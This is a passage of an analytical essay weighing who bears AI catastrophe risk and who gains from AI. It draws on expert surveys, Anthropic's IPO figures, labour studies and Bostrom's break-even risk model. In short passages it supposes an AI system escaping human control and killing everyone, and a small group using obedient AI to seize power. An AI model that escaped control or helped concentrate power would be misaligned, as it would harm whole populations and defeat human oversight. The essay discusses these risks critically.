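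Food shortages tend to be even more unequal, because people can starve near food they can't afford. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that Bengal's food supply in 1943 was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, yet by his estimate about three million people died. Wartime spending had pushed up the price of rice far faster than the wages of rural labourers. Political standing also mattered, since the authorities secured cheap rice for workers in Calcutta whom they thought important to the war, while destitute villagers died in the city's streets.

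Other scholars dispute Sen's supply figures and think the shortage was larger. Even on their view, most of the people who died were poor. If AI-enabled sabotage halved the world's grain trade, the investor would pay more for bread, while the girl's safety would depend on whether her family grew its own grain.

### What experts expect by 2030

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so nobody can count its victims as WHO counted those of COVID-19. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) instead surveyed experts with the Delphi method. Participants in a Delphi study answer a questionnaire anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

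The questionnaire listed 24 risks, and the experts rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as usual, and once assuming that they would take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for four of the five risks the experts judged most severe.

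| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapon design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% probability of catastrophic harm. None fell below 5% even with precautions.

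Saeri and colleagues make clear that the percentages are averages of personal judgments, not measured frequencies. They also warn that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records. The rows cannot be added because one event could count under several of them.

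The threshold for "catastrophic" was also lower than the word may suggest. An outcome qualified if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or caused a comparable intangible harm, such as a global loss of privacy. COVID-19 killed more than twenty times the number of people in the first criterion. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, so a 21.5% chance of exactly that toll would give an average person about a 1 in 37,000 chance of dying. A disaster that kills 800 million people is much closer to what this report means by a catastrophe, and Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments with estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for the chance of one by 2030.

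The experts also rated how vulnerable different groups are, on a scale from 1 to 5 that combined contact with AI and sensitivity to harm. AI users and members of the public affected by AI scored 4 or 5 on nearly every risk. Developers typically scored 3 or 4, and the companies that supply computing power and data scored 2 on most risks. This is some evidence against premise 1, but it is weaker than it first appears, because the developers' scores reflect lawsuits, bad publicity and regulation, which are very different from dying in a pandemic.

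The groups were also defined by role rather than wealth or country, so the girl is in the same group as a retired banker in Zurich if neither uses AI. Few of the experts came from places like hers. Of those who gave a region, 79% came from Europe or North America, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. Their ratings of industries may be more relevant to her. They rated information, finance and national security as especially vulnerable, and agriculture as less so because it uses less AI. This fits the suggestion that a cyberattack would reach her village late.

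### If a few people rule

In the Delphi survey, "centralisation of power" covers anything from an unfair division of profits to permanent authoritarian rule. In the extreme case, a small group uses obedient AI to take control of a country or the world and keeps everyone else in subjection. The rulers are not exposed to this risk at all, because the event that ruins other people's lives is the one they were hoping for.

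Most rich people would not be among the rulers, and even the plotters can't be sure beforehand that they will win. Suppose one of three rival groups is certain to seize power, and each is equally likely to do so. A member of one group then has a two-thirds chance of ending up as a subject. The girl belongs to no group, so her exposure is 1. The investor's exposure is also 1 if he has backed none of the three, however much money he has.

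With machines doing all the work, the rulers could keep billions of subjects in comfort while giving up almost nothing, but the comfort would last only as long as they cared to provide it. Rulers in the past have needed people to grow food, pay taxes and fight, which gave their subjects some power to resist. Saeri and colleagues cite an argument that this power may weaken as AI replaces human labour and thought. A ruler who needed nobody could still be generous, but he could also be cruel if he enjoyed dominating people.

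Exposure could also be unequal in a milder way, without a tyrant. In *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, Lechuga López and Lara (2026) criticize discussions of human-level AI for often treating its social effects as the same for all populations. In their worst case, people in the Global South become "functionally irrelevant" to global systems. They also describe a best case, in which AI gives everyone access to knowledge and essential services wherever they live, so the worst case is a warning rather than a forecast.

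Unequal exposure may also make a catastrophe more likely, because a developer who would die in an extinction has a selfish reason to prevent it, while someone who expects to end up ruling has one to press ahead.

### Choosing, controlling and knowing

Suppose instead that AI will either kill everyone or do no harm. The girl and the chief executive of an AI company face the same probability of death, but he chose to take part and she did not. People generally care whether a risk is chosen. The engineer Chauncey Starr, in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), estimated that the public accepts risks about a thousand times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones with similar benefits. Psychologists including Baruch Fischhoff and Paul Slovic later questioned whether voluntariness explains the difference, because involuntary risks are often more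 dreaded and harder to control.

The executive would face the danger from rival companies even if he resigned, but he can lower *p* for everybody by delaying a release or paying for more testing, while she can do almost nothing. The Delphi experts scored developers of general-purpose AI 4 or 5 for responsibility on nearly all the risks, and affected members of the public 2 or 3 on most. One expert wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". The scores are imperfect evidence about control, because the question combined the ability to reduce a risk with the duty to do so.

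Finally, he knows about the danger and can read his company's internal test results, while she has never heard of AI. UNAIDS makes a similar point about COVID-19, that unequal education left many people unable to understand fully the risks they faced. The girl can't object to a project she doesn't know exists, though her ignorance does spare her some worry. Similarly, a doctor who hides a diagnosis spares his patient worry but takes away her chance to prepare or to ask for a second opinion.

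This counts against premise 2, because two people can face the same risk on very different terms. It doesn't refute premise 1, which is only about probabilities.

### Where the premise holds

A dangerous event may not settle in advance which catastrophe follows. An AI system that escapes human control might kill everyone, or it might do something that many people survive. Let *q* be the probability that the event leads to extinction, and let *e* be a person's exposure if it doesn't. Her exposure to the event as a whole is then

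*q* + (1 − *q*)*e*.

Suppose the girl's *e* is 0.4 and the investor's is 0.1. These numbers are invented, but the effect of changing *q* is general.

| Probability of extinction, *q* | Girl's exposure | Investor's exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.19 |

So premise 1 holds for extinction, and nearly holds for any event that would probably end in it. It is false for pandemics and famines that many people survive, because money and political standing would usually help the investor. It probably also fails for attacks on infrastructure, though the girl might be safer than the investor for the first few weeks. It fails most clearly when a few people seize power, because those people escape the harm altogether.

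## Who gains from AI, and how much

Everyone is equally exposed to extinction, so any difference between the prospects of the girl in Azerbaijan and those of the investor must come from what they gain if things go well. Until recently, outsiders could only guess at the largest gains, because the leading AI companies were private. That changed in October 2026, when Anthropic published a prospectus, the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the public. Its shares began trading on 19 November.

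### Developers and their staff

Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, at $83 a share. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* that its 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion at that price, or about $44 million each. The seven founders held about $19.9 billion each.

Individual holdings differ widely from the average, and Anthropic has not disclosed how the shares are divided among its staff. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimated that about 5,100 employees held shares worth more than $1 million and about 600 held more than $100 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. The research firm Sacra estimated only about 2,800 millionaires, even including former employees, because it assumed a lower share price and counted only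 *vested* shares, which staff have already earned by staying long enough. Reuters could not verify either estimate, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*.

Anthropic's own disclosure has firmer figures. On 30 September, holders of its share options had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested. Some of these gains went to people outside research. In 2024 Anthropic advertised for an assistant to manage calendars and expense claims, and promised shares as "a major component of the total compensation". Options granted that year let staff buy shares at an average of $1.30. An assistant with 10,000 of these options (a hypothetical number) would have gained $817,000 at the IPO price.

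Most of this wealth is still on paper. Shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, which made the founders and staff worth about $433 billion together. *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) cites an analysis that this is more than the poorest third of Americans own. The share price then fell 9% to about $88, which would have reduced the total to about $390 billion, though Fore puts it nearer $350 billion. The founders have sold a small part of their holdings. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each sold 3,378,378 shares in the IPO, which comes to about $280 million before fees and tax. They have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares.

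Running an AI company does not guarantee a fortune from it. NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* reports that Sam Altman took no shares in OpenAI and now says he regrets it, while his co-founder Greg Brockman had a stake valued at nearly $30 billion earlier in 2026. Altman is still rich, mostly from investments in other companies.

### Investors

Amazon and Google sell AI models that compete with Anthropic's, but together they also own 28% of the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, values the stakes listed in the final prospectus at about $308 billion at the IPO price. The two companies had invested roughly $51 billion, so their paper gain was about $260 billion.

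Google and Amazon also earn money from Anthropic as suppliers. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Much of what customers pay for AI will therefore go to the owners of data centres and chip companies.

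OpenAI is still private, so its figures come mostly from press reports and are less reliable. The table compares the two companies.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation, November 2026 | About $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Recent revenue | $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 | About $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Operating loss in the same period | $0.7 billion | $10.9 billion, not counting shares given to staff |
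| Large outside owners | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4% | Microsoft about 27%, OpenAI Foundation about 26%, SoftBank perhaps 13% |
| Where the figures come from | Prospectus, except the valuation | Press reports, unaudited |

OpenAI's valuation, revenue and loss come from Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which relays reports by CNBC. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that an unnamed source gave Reuters a higher revenue figure, equivalent to $50 billion a year. Microsoft's and the foundation's stakes come from Pritchard's *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026), published on a little-known technology site. They match the terms of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, but the sale of new shares since then has probably diluted them. SoftBank's stake is an outside estimate given in *SoftBank вложил в OpenAI последний транш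 в 10 миллиардов 1 октября* (2026).

Anthropic also reported a pre-tax loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but nearly all of it was an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that lenders could exchange for shares, and as the company became more valuable, those notes became a larger liability on paper. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives the operating loss as $693 million, on revenue fourteen times higher than a year earlier.

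Ordinary savers own shares in some of these companies too. By the end of the year, index funds, which hold many people's pensions, may buy up to 30% of the shares that Anthropic offered, according to an estimate in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). But Anthropic offered only 980 million of its roughly 13 billion shares, so the funds would own at most about 2% of the company. Savers also own shares in Amazon, Google and Microsoft through their pensions, and Azerbaijan's state oil fund invests in foreign shares, so even the girl may have a tiny indirect stake.

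Investors can also lose. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell more than 11% between early October and Anthropic's debut, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, citing CNBC, reports that OpenAI raised only half the $30 billion it had first sought. An investor who bought Anthropic shares in 2021 and sold them in November 2026 made a very large profit, but one who bought at the opening price of $111.50 had lost about a fifth of her money within days.

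### Why most of the value might go to everyone else

Share prices measure what the owners of a technology expect to keep, which can be a small part of what the technology is worth. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated the share innovators keep by studying how much profits rose with productivity in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He found that customers got nearly all the benefit of innovation as prices fell. He estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total social value of their innovations.

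Two numbers lie behind this result. Nordhaus estimated that innovators first captured about 7% of the value, and he judged that rivals then eroded their profits by about 20% a year. A simplified model shows how the numbers combine. Let an innovation be worth the same amount to society every year, let α be the share that innovators capture at first, let λ be the yearly rate at which this share shrinks, and let *r* be the rate at which people discount the future. Over all time, innovators keep

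α*r* / (*r* + λ).

With *r* at 9%, the model reproduces Nordhaus's result. The other rows below use invented numbers.

| Share captured at first, α | Yearly erosion, λ | Share kept over all time |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20% | 2.2% |
| 7% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 40% | 20% | 12.4% |
| 40% | 5% | 25.7% |

If the 2.2% figure held for AI, the fortunes in San Francisco would imply far larger benefits elsewhere. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion would correspond to about $68 trillion of value to society, or more than $8,000 for every person alive. This is the best argument that the gains are not concentrated.

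But Nordhaus's figure is an average over half a century of ordinary innovations, and AI may differ from them. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop" by using AI to build better AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. If a company's lead helped it to extend that lead, its λ, the rate at which its extra profits erode, could be close to zero. But competition is currently fierce. OpenAI has cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that it may cut them again, which is the sort of pressure on profits Nordhaus had in mind. His estimate also doesn't show how the gains were divided among people other than producers. Americans were the main customers in the economy he studied, so the 97.8% went mainly to them and not to villages in Azerbaijan.

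### People who use AI without paying

OpenAI told investors that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users. So nearly 1.2 billion people use it every week, and more than a billion of them pay nothing. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter comes to about $9 for each weekly user. Much of that money goes to research rather than answering questions, but for now OpenAI's investors are partly paying for other people's use of ChatGPT.

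Economists call the difference between what something is worth to a person and what she pays for it her *consumer surplus*. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated it for AI in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025). They asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month, and the average answer was $98. With about 82 million adult users, this came to $97 billion for 2024. The main AI companies earned about $7 billion from these products in the United States that year, so users got more than nine-tenths of the combined value.

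This is good evidence that users value free or cheap AI, but it probably overstates what they would lose if nobody had it. A student may want a lot of money to give up a chatbot while her classmates keep theirs, but much less if everyone has to give it up. The survey also covered only Americans. A user in a poor country might ask for fewer dollars even if the chatbot helped her more, because $98 is a large sum there.

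Anthropic's direct customers are mostly businesses, and its five largest supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The savings these businesses make by using AI reach the public only if competition forces them to lower their prices. A bank that uses AI to check loan applications might keep the savings or pass them on to borrowers.

### Workers

Workers gain if AI makes them more productive and their employers pay them more as a result. AI can make workers more productive. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant to different teams at different times. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and novices improved the most. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, so workers in poorer countries can also benefit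 from these tools.

Evidence that the gains raise workers' pay is weaker. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as teaching and accounting, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Users said chatbots saved them about 3% of their working time, but their earnings and hours had barely changed, and Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects larger than 1%. The study covers only the first two years of chatbots in a country with strong unions, so it is weak evidence about the effects of later systems elsewhere.

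AI may already be hurting some young workers. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen analysed American payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They found that by mid-2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held up. The researchers adjusted for shocks that hit whole firms, but it is hard to rule out other causes, such as technology companies cutting back after hiring too many people.

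How much workers gain from AI can't be inferred from how much everyone else gains. Suppose an AI system does a job for $5,000 that used to pay a woman $50,000. Her employer or its customers save $45,000 and the AI company earns $5,000, but she loses $50,000, so the gains and losses cancel out. Society gains only when she finds something else useful to do, and she gains only if it pays her more than the old job. In the best case for AI she soon does, as most workers displaced by earlier machines eventually did, though it sometimes took them a long time.

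### Countries

A person has to be online to use a chatbot. *Facts and Figures 2025*, from the UN's International Telecommunication Union, estimated that 6 billion people were online and 2.2 billion had no access. The agency uses national surveys and fills the gaps with its own estimates. About 94% of people in high-income countries used the internet, compared with 23% in low-income countries. Azerbaijan is a middle-income country where most people are online, so the girl is more likely to be able to use a chatbot than a girl in Chad.

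AI use differs less between rich and poor countries than internet access does. In *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, Microsoft estimated use from activity on its own products, adjusted for internet access and the devices people own. In the second half of 2025, 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 14.1% in the Global South. Use grew at nearly the same rate in both regions, so people in the North were about 1.75 times as likely to use AI in both halves of the year. The gap still grew from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points in six months, which Microsoft described as a widening divide.

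Heavier and more specialised use of AI is more unequal across countries. Anthropic's *Economic Index* of September 2025 divided each country's share of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model, by its share of the world's working-age population. A score of 1 means a country uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population. Israel scored 7, the United States 3.6, India about 0.3 and Nigeria 0.2. A country with 1% higher income per person tended to have 0.7% more use per person. These figures exaggerate the inequality in AI use generally, because Claude is popular with programmers and is one of several chatbots.

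Computing capacity is more concentrated than AI use. Another Microsoft report from 2025 found that the United States and China hosted 86% of the world's data-centre capacity. The UN's trade and development agency, UNCTAD, calculated in its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* that 100 companies, most of them American or Chinese, funded 40% of all corporate research and development. A country without data centres can rent computing power from abroad, but the money then leaves the country, and a foreign government may be able to cut off the supply.

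Forecasts suggest the same pattern. In *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries, given differences in countries' industries, readiness for AI and access to data and chips. People in poorer countries are more hopeful. In a survey for the UN Development Programme's *Human Development Report 2025*, about two-thirds of respondents in countries with low or medium development expected to use AI for education, health or work within a year. They may not be able to afford all the AI they expect to use, but free chatbots make their hope more realistic than it would have been for most earlier technologies.

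### A million dollars for a founder and for a village

These figures mostly measure money, but fairness presumably depends on how well people's lives go. An extra million dollars would help a village a great deal but make almost no difference to a billionaire. A common way to model this is to assume that a person's welfare rises by the same amount each time her wealth doubles, which makes welfare a logarithmic function of wealth.

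Suppose a founder with $19.9 billion receives another $1 million. His welfare rises by

ln(1 + 1,000,000 / 19,900,000,000) ≈ 0.00005.

If the same million is divided among 500 villagers who own $3,000 each, every villager gets $2,000. Each villager's welfare rises by ln(5,000 / 3,000) ≈ 0.51, and the village's total rises by about 255. On this model, the money does about five million times as much good in the village. The exact figure depends on the assumptions, but it is very large on any plausible model.

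On this model, the gains from AI are less unequal than they look in dollars. Forbes expected the IPO to roughly double each founder's fortune, which would be worth no more to a founder than going from $3,000 to $6,000 would be to the girl's family. If AI brought her village a good doctor and a patient teacher, she might gain more than a founder did. But the same reasoning makes it harder to justify keeping the money in San Francisco, where it does so little good.

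The founders gained the most money, but some employees gained more welfare. An employee whose wealth rose from $100,000 to the average of $44 million saw it double almost nine times. By comparison, $98 a month is about 2% of income for an American who earns $60,000 a year. So the welfare gains are still concentrated among the people who got in early.

Wealth also brings power, which the logarithm leaves out. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, so they have a lot of influence over how much risk the company imposes on everyone else. A founder could keep that influence even after giving away all their money.

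### What people have now and what they have been promised

Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that the company estimated that the world's knowledge work was worth $40 trillion in 2025, and effectively presented this as its opportunity. That is much larger than Anthropic's current revenue, but most of it is what people already earn for their work, not new wealth. The company also said that AI might help cure diseases such as cancer. Such cures would be new gains, as would the longer lives that some expect from superintelligence.

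Medical advances can reach poor people, but many may die before they do. In 2000, a year's supply of the drugs that control HIV cost more than $10,000. The Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a version for about $350 in 2001, and prices later fell below $100. Millions of people now take these drugs in countries that could never have afforded the original price. But effective treatment had been available in rich countries since 1996, and millions of Africans died before it reached them. If AI discovered a cure for cancer, the cure might take as long to reach poor people, or less time if it were cheap to make.

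The timing of the gains matters too. An early investor can sell his shares today and spend the money whether or not superintelligence arrives. The girl will get most of what she might gain only if AI does not cause a catastrophe and somebody then decides to share. Help from small, harmless models doesn't count here, since she could have it without the danger.

The evidence supports different conclusions for each group:

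| Group | Gains already received | Gains still promised | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers and staff | Hundreds of billions of dollars at Anthropic alone, mostly on paper | A share of a much larger market | Strong for the total, weak for how staff divide it |
| Investors | About $260 billion on paper for Amazon and Google from Anthropic | The same, with a real chance of loss | Strong for Anthropic, weaker for OpenAI |
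| Users | Cheap or free help for over a billion people | Cures and longer lives | Fair for Americans, thin for everyone else |
| Workers | Some time saved, little or no extra pay, possible losses for the young | Higher pay, if new work replaces the old | Early and disputed |
| Rich countries | Most of the ownership, with heavier use | Faster growth | Fairly strong |
| Poor countries | Growing use, with little ownership or computing power | Better schools and clinics | Fair for use, weak for welfare |

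Building AI has already made several thousand people rich, while most of the girl's gains from it are still only forecast. This is true even if Nordhaus is right that the people who build a technology keep only a very small share of its value.

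## Working out each person's net prospect

To find out whether the danger is worth it for the investor or for the girl, we have to weigh what each could lose against what each could gain. We can measure both in years of good life. A year about as good as the ones a person has now counts as one, and a year twice as good counts as two. A sum of money counts as the number of extra years that would be just as good for that person.

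### Three people and one gamble

Let *p* be the probability that AI causes a catastrophe that kills everyone. Let *V* be the number of good years a person has left under the baseline, and *G* the extra good years she gets if AI succeeds. For now, the baseline is a world in which nobody ever builds advanced AI.

Under this baseline she has *V* years. If somebody builds AI, she has *V* + *G* years with probability 1 − *p* and none with probability *p*. Her *net prospect* is the difference between the two:

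(1 − *p*)(*V* + *G*) − *V* = (1 − *p*)*G* − *pV*.

The first term on the right is her expected benefit and the second is her expected loss. The two are equal when

*p* = *G* / (*V* + *G*),

which is her *break-even risk*. She comes out ahead if the true risk is lower and behind if it is higher.

Suppose an investor, an office worker in a rich country and a farmer in a poor one each have 40 good years left, and *p* is 5%.

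| | Extra good years, *G* | Net prospect | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | 20 | +17 | 33% |
| Office worker | 5 | +2.75 | 11% |
| Farmer | 0.4 | −1.62 | 1% |

The values of *G* are invented to show the structure of the problem, since the evidence about actual gains is much too patchy to estimate them. *V* also differs with age and health, because a healthy girl has more years to lose than a sick old man.

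Each of the three faces the same expected loss of two years, which is 5% of 40. In return, the investor gets 19 expected years, but the farmer gets less than five months.

Who gains depends on *p*. At 0.1%, all three people gain. At 5%, the farmer loses. At 20%, only the investor gains, and at 40%, even he would be better off without AI.

The example assumes extinction, so everyone's exposure is 1. If some people survive, a person with exposure *e* has an expected loss of *peV*, assuming that survivors keep their remaining years but nobody gets the gains. If the farmer's exposure is 0.70 and the investor's is 0.55, as in the earlier example of an event with an even chance of ending in extinction, the farmer's net prospect is −1.02 years and the investor's is +17.9 years. The gap between them is 18.92 years, compared with 18.62 when both exposures are 1, so in this example the unequal gains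 matter far more than the unequal exposure.

### A break-even risk of 97%

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that, for people alive today, even a very high risk of extinction could be worth taking. It considers only their interests and leaves future generations to later work.

His simplest model has the same form as the three-person example. The average person has about 40 years left. Suppose superintelligence leads to medicine that keeps everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live about 1 / 0.0007 ≈ 1,400 more years on average. So *V* is 40, *G* is 1,360, and the break-even risk is 1,360 / 1,400, or about 97%.

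Bostrom thinks 1,400 years is conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infectious diseases. But the result doesn't require a gain that large. If the treatment added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33%, the same as the investor's.

He takes such gambles seriously mainly because the alternative isn't safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and without some medical breakthrough everyone now alive will die too, most of them within a few decades. He therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. She might die on the operating table, but without surgery the disease will probably kill her soon, and if the operation succeeds she gets many more years in better health. He rejects the popular comparison of AI development to Russian roulette, because a player who declines to play loses nothing.

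The analogy is right that people have a limited number of years without AI, and a calculation that treated those years as endless would be badly wrong. But the heart patient decides for herself whether to have the operation and keeps the extra years if it works, while the farmer has not agreed to anything and the extra years might go to other people.

### Who gets the treatment

The paper's section on distribution is mostly about who should want superintelligence soon. Old and sick people can't wait long. Poor and miserable people have less to lose from a gamble and more to gain if it succeeds. Bostrom concludes that anyone who gives extra weight to the interests of the worse off has a reason to favour an earlier launch. He considers the reply that poor countries have young populations, who can wait, but finds that people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.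 He mentions that the citizens of a leading country, or the people who take part in a successful launch, might gain disproportionately, but leaves this outside the paper's scope.

It is hard to set aside, because the poor have more to gain only if they actually get the treatment. Suppose a person has probability *a* of getting it and otherwise lives out her 40 years as before. Her *G* is then 1,360*a*, and her break-even risk is

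1,360*a* / (40 + 1,360*a*).

The table shows how quickly this falls. The last column discounts future years at 3% a year, one of the rates Bostrom uses in his more elaborate models.

| Chance of getting the treatment | Break-even risk | Break-even risk with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 44% |
| 10% | 77% | 7% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.08% |

Discounting makes so much difference because most of the 1,400 years are very far away. At 3%, 40 expected years are worth about 18 today, and 1,400 are worth only about 33. People disagree about whether anyone should care less about a year just because it comes later. But people do seem to value additional years less when they already expect many. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. When he allows for this, the best policy becomes somewhat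 more cautious.

The undiscounted column also supports his side, because if *p* is 5%, anyone with a better than 1 in 650 chance of getting the treatment comes out ahead. For the farmer's *G* to be only 0.4, his chance would have to be about 1 in 3,400, which seems very pessimistic about a drug that might be cheap to copy. A *G* of 0.4 is easier to believe for a more modest treatment, such as one that added 20 years and reached one in 50 people like him.

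If Bostrom is right about the size of the benefit, getting the treatment late would matter much less to the farmer than never getting it. Suppose he is certain to be offered the 1,400-year treatment, but ten years after everybody in California. With a constant 2.5% yearly risk of death, which is Bostrom's simplification, he has a 78% chance of living long enough to receive it, and his break-even risk is still about 96% without discounting. A fifty-year wait would reduce it only to about 91%.

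On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, it is bad to die before about seventy, but living far beyond that adds little value. A 30-year-old who already expects to reach seventy would then gain almost nothing from longer life itself, and AI would have to make her remaining years much better to justify a large risk. Bostrom replies that extra years look unattractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which the treatment would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is decent evidence against the full cup view, but it comes from people near the end of an ordinary life and is a poor guide to the value of living past 800.

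### Whether a longer life expectancy is enough

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, attacks the paper for leaving out future generations, whose existence is also at stake. He rejects the defence that the calculation only explores one perspective, because Bostrom chose which perspective to publish first. This is a little harsh, since Bostrom says clearly in the paper that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy. But the omission is a major one, and a reader who cares even slightly about future generations should want a lower risk than is acceptable under these models.

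Häggström's next objection is about what existing people want. He guesses that an ordinary person, asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 she would accept in return for living to 1,000, would not say 95%, 20%, or even 1%. He cites no survey, and people are bad at answering questions about probabilities like these. Still, it would be odd to tell her that the gamble is good for her based on a preference for long life that she doesn't have.

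Häggström also points out that the paper doesn't discuss consent. He grants that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of humanity before building superintelligence. A net prospect can't settle this, because it measures how a gamble turns out for someone on average, not whether she agreed to it. Similarly, the patient must give the heart surgeon permission even if the operation is clearly in her interest.

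The 97% is troubling because Bostrom's formula would also favor a lottery that almost everyone would think monstrous. Suppose officials picked 97% of humanity by lot, killed them, and gave everyone else 1,400 years. Before the draw, each person's life expectancy would be 3% of 1,400, or 42 years. This is two years more than the baseline and the same as in a gamble with a 97% risk of extinction. The formula treats the two alike, and Bostrom says in a note that *p* can stand for the expected fraction of people who die. The gamble seems worse in one respect, because the lottery is certain to leave survivors who can have children and carry on what people value, while the gamble will probably leave nobody.

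A defender of the model could reply that officials in the lottery deliberately kill people, which may be worse than taking a risk that nobody wants to come true. The lottery also leaves people extremely unequal, so an egalitarian could object to it without objecting to the gamble. These replies explain some of the horror, but they don't show that an arrangement is acceptable whenever it raises everyone's life expectancy, and Bostrom doesn't claim that it is.

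### When the gain is money

The case for taking the risk is strongest if AI lengthens people's lives, because they then stand to gain more of what they risk losing. If AI mainly makes people richer, whether the risk is worth taking depends on how quickly extra money matters less to them as their wealth grows.

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, works this out with a simple model. Each year of using advanced AI raises everybody's consumption by 10% and carries a small probability of extinction, which he calls δ. Another year is worth it if

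10% > δ × *v*,

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $40,000 a year on average and value a year of life at about $250,000, so *v* is roughly 6. If δ is 1%, the expected loss is 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than 10%, and they should go ahead. As they get richer, life becomes more valuable compared with further consumption. They should stop when *v* reaches 10.

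How soon this happens depends on a number γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls. When γ is 1, welfare is logarithmic, as in the comparison of the founder with the villagers. When γ is 2 or 3, each doubling of consumption does less good than the one before, and welfare can never rise above a fixed ceiling. With δ at 1%, Jones finds:

| γ | Years of use | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
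|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

With δ at 2%, the expected loss is 12% from the start, so using AI for even one year is a mistake in all three cases. Jones says he made up both values of δ, so the results show how sensitive the answer is to δ but don't establish the correct answer.

When γ is 2 in Jones's model, the average American's welfare is 6 and the ceiling is 7. Infinite wealth would raise welfare by only 1, so *V* is 6 and *G* is 1, and the break-even formula gives a risk of 1/7, or about 14%. On this view, nobody with an ordinary American life should accept a 15% chance of extinction for any amount of money. Jones makes an exception for AI that reduces mortality, which he and Bostrom think could make large risks bearable.

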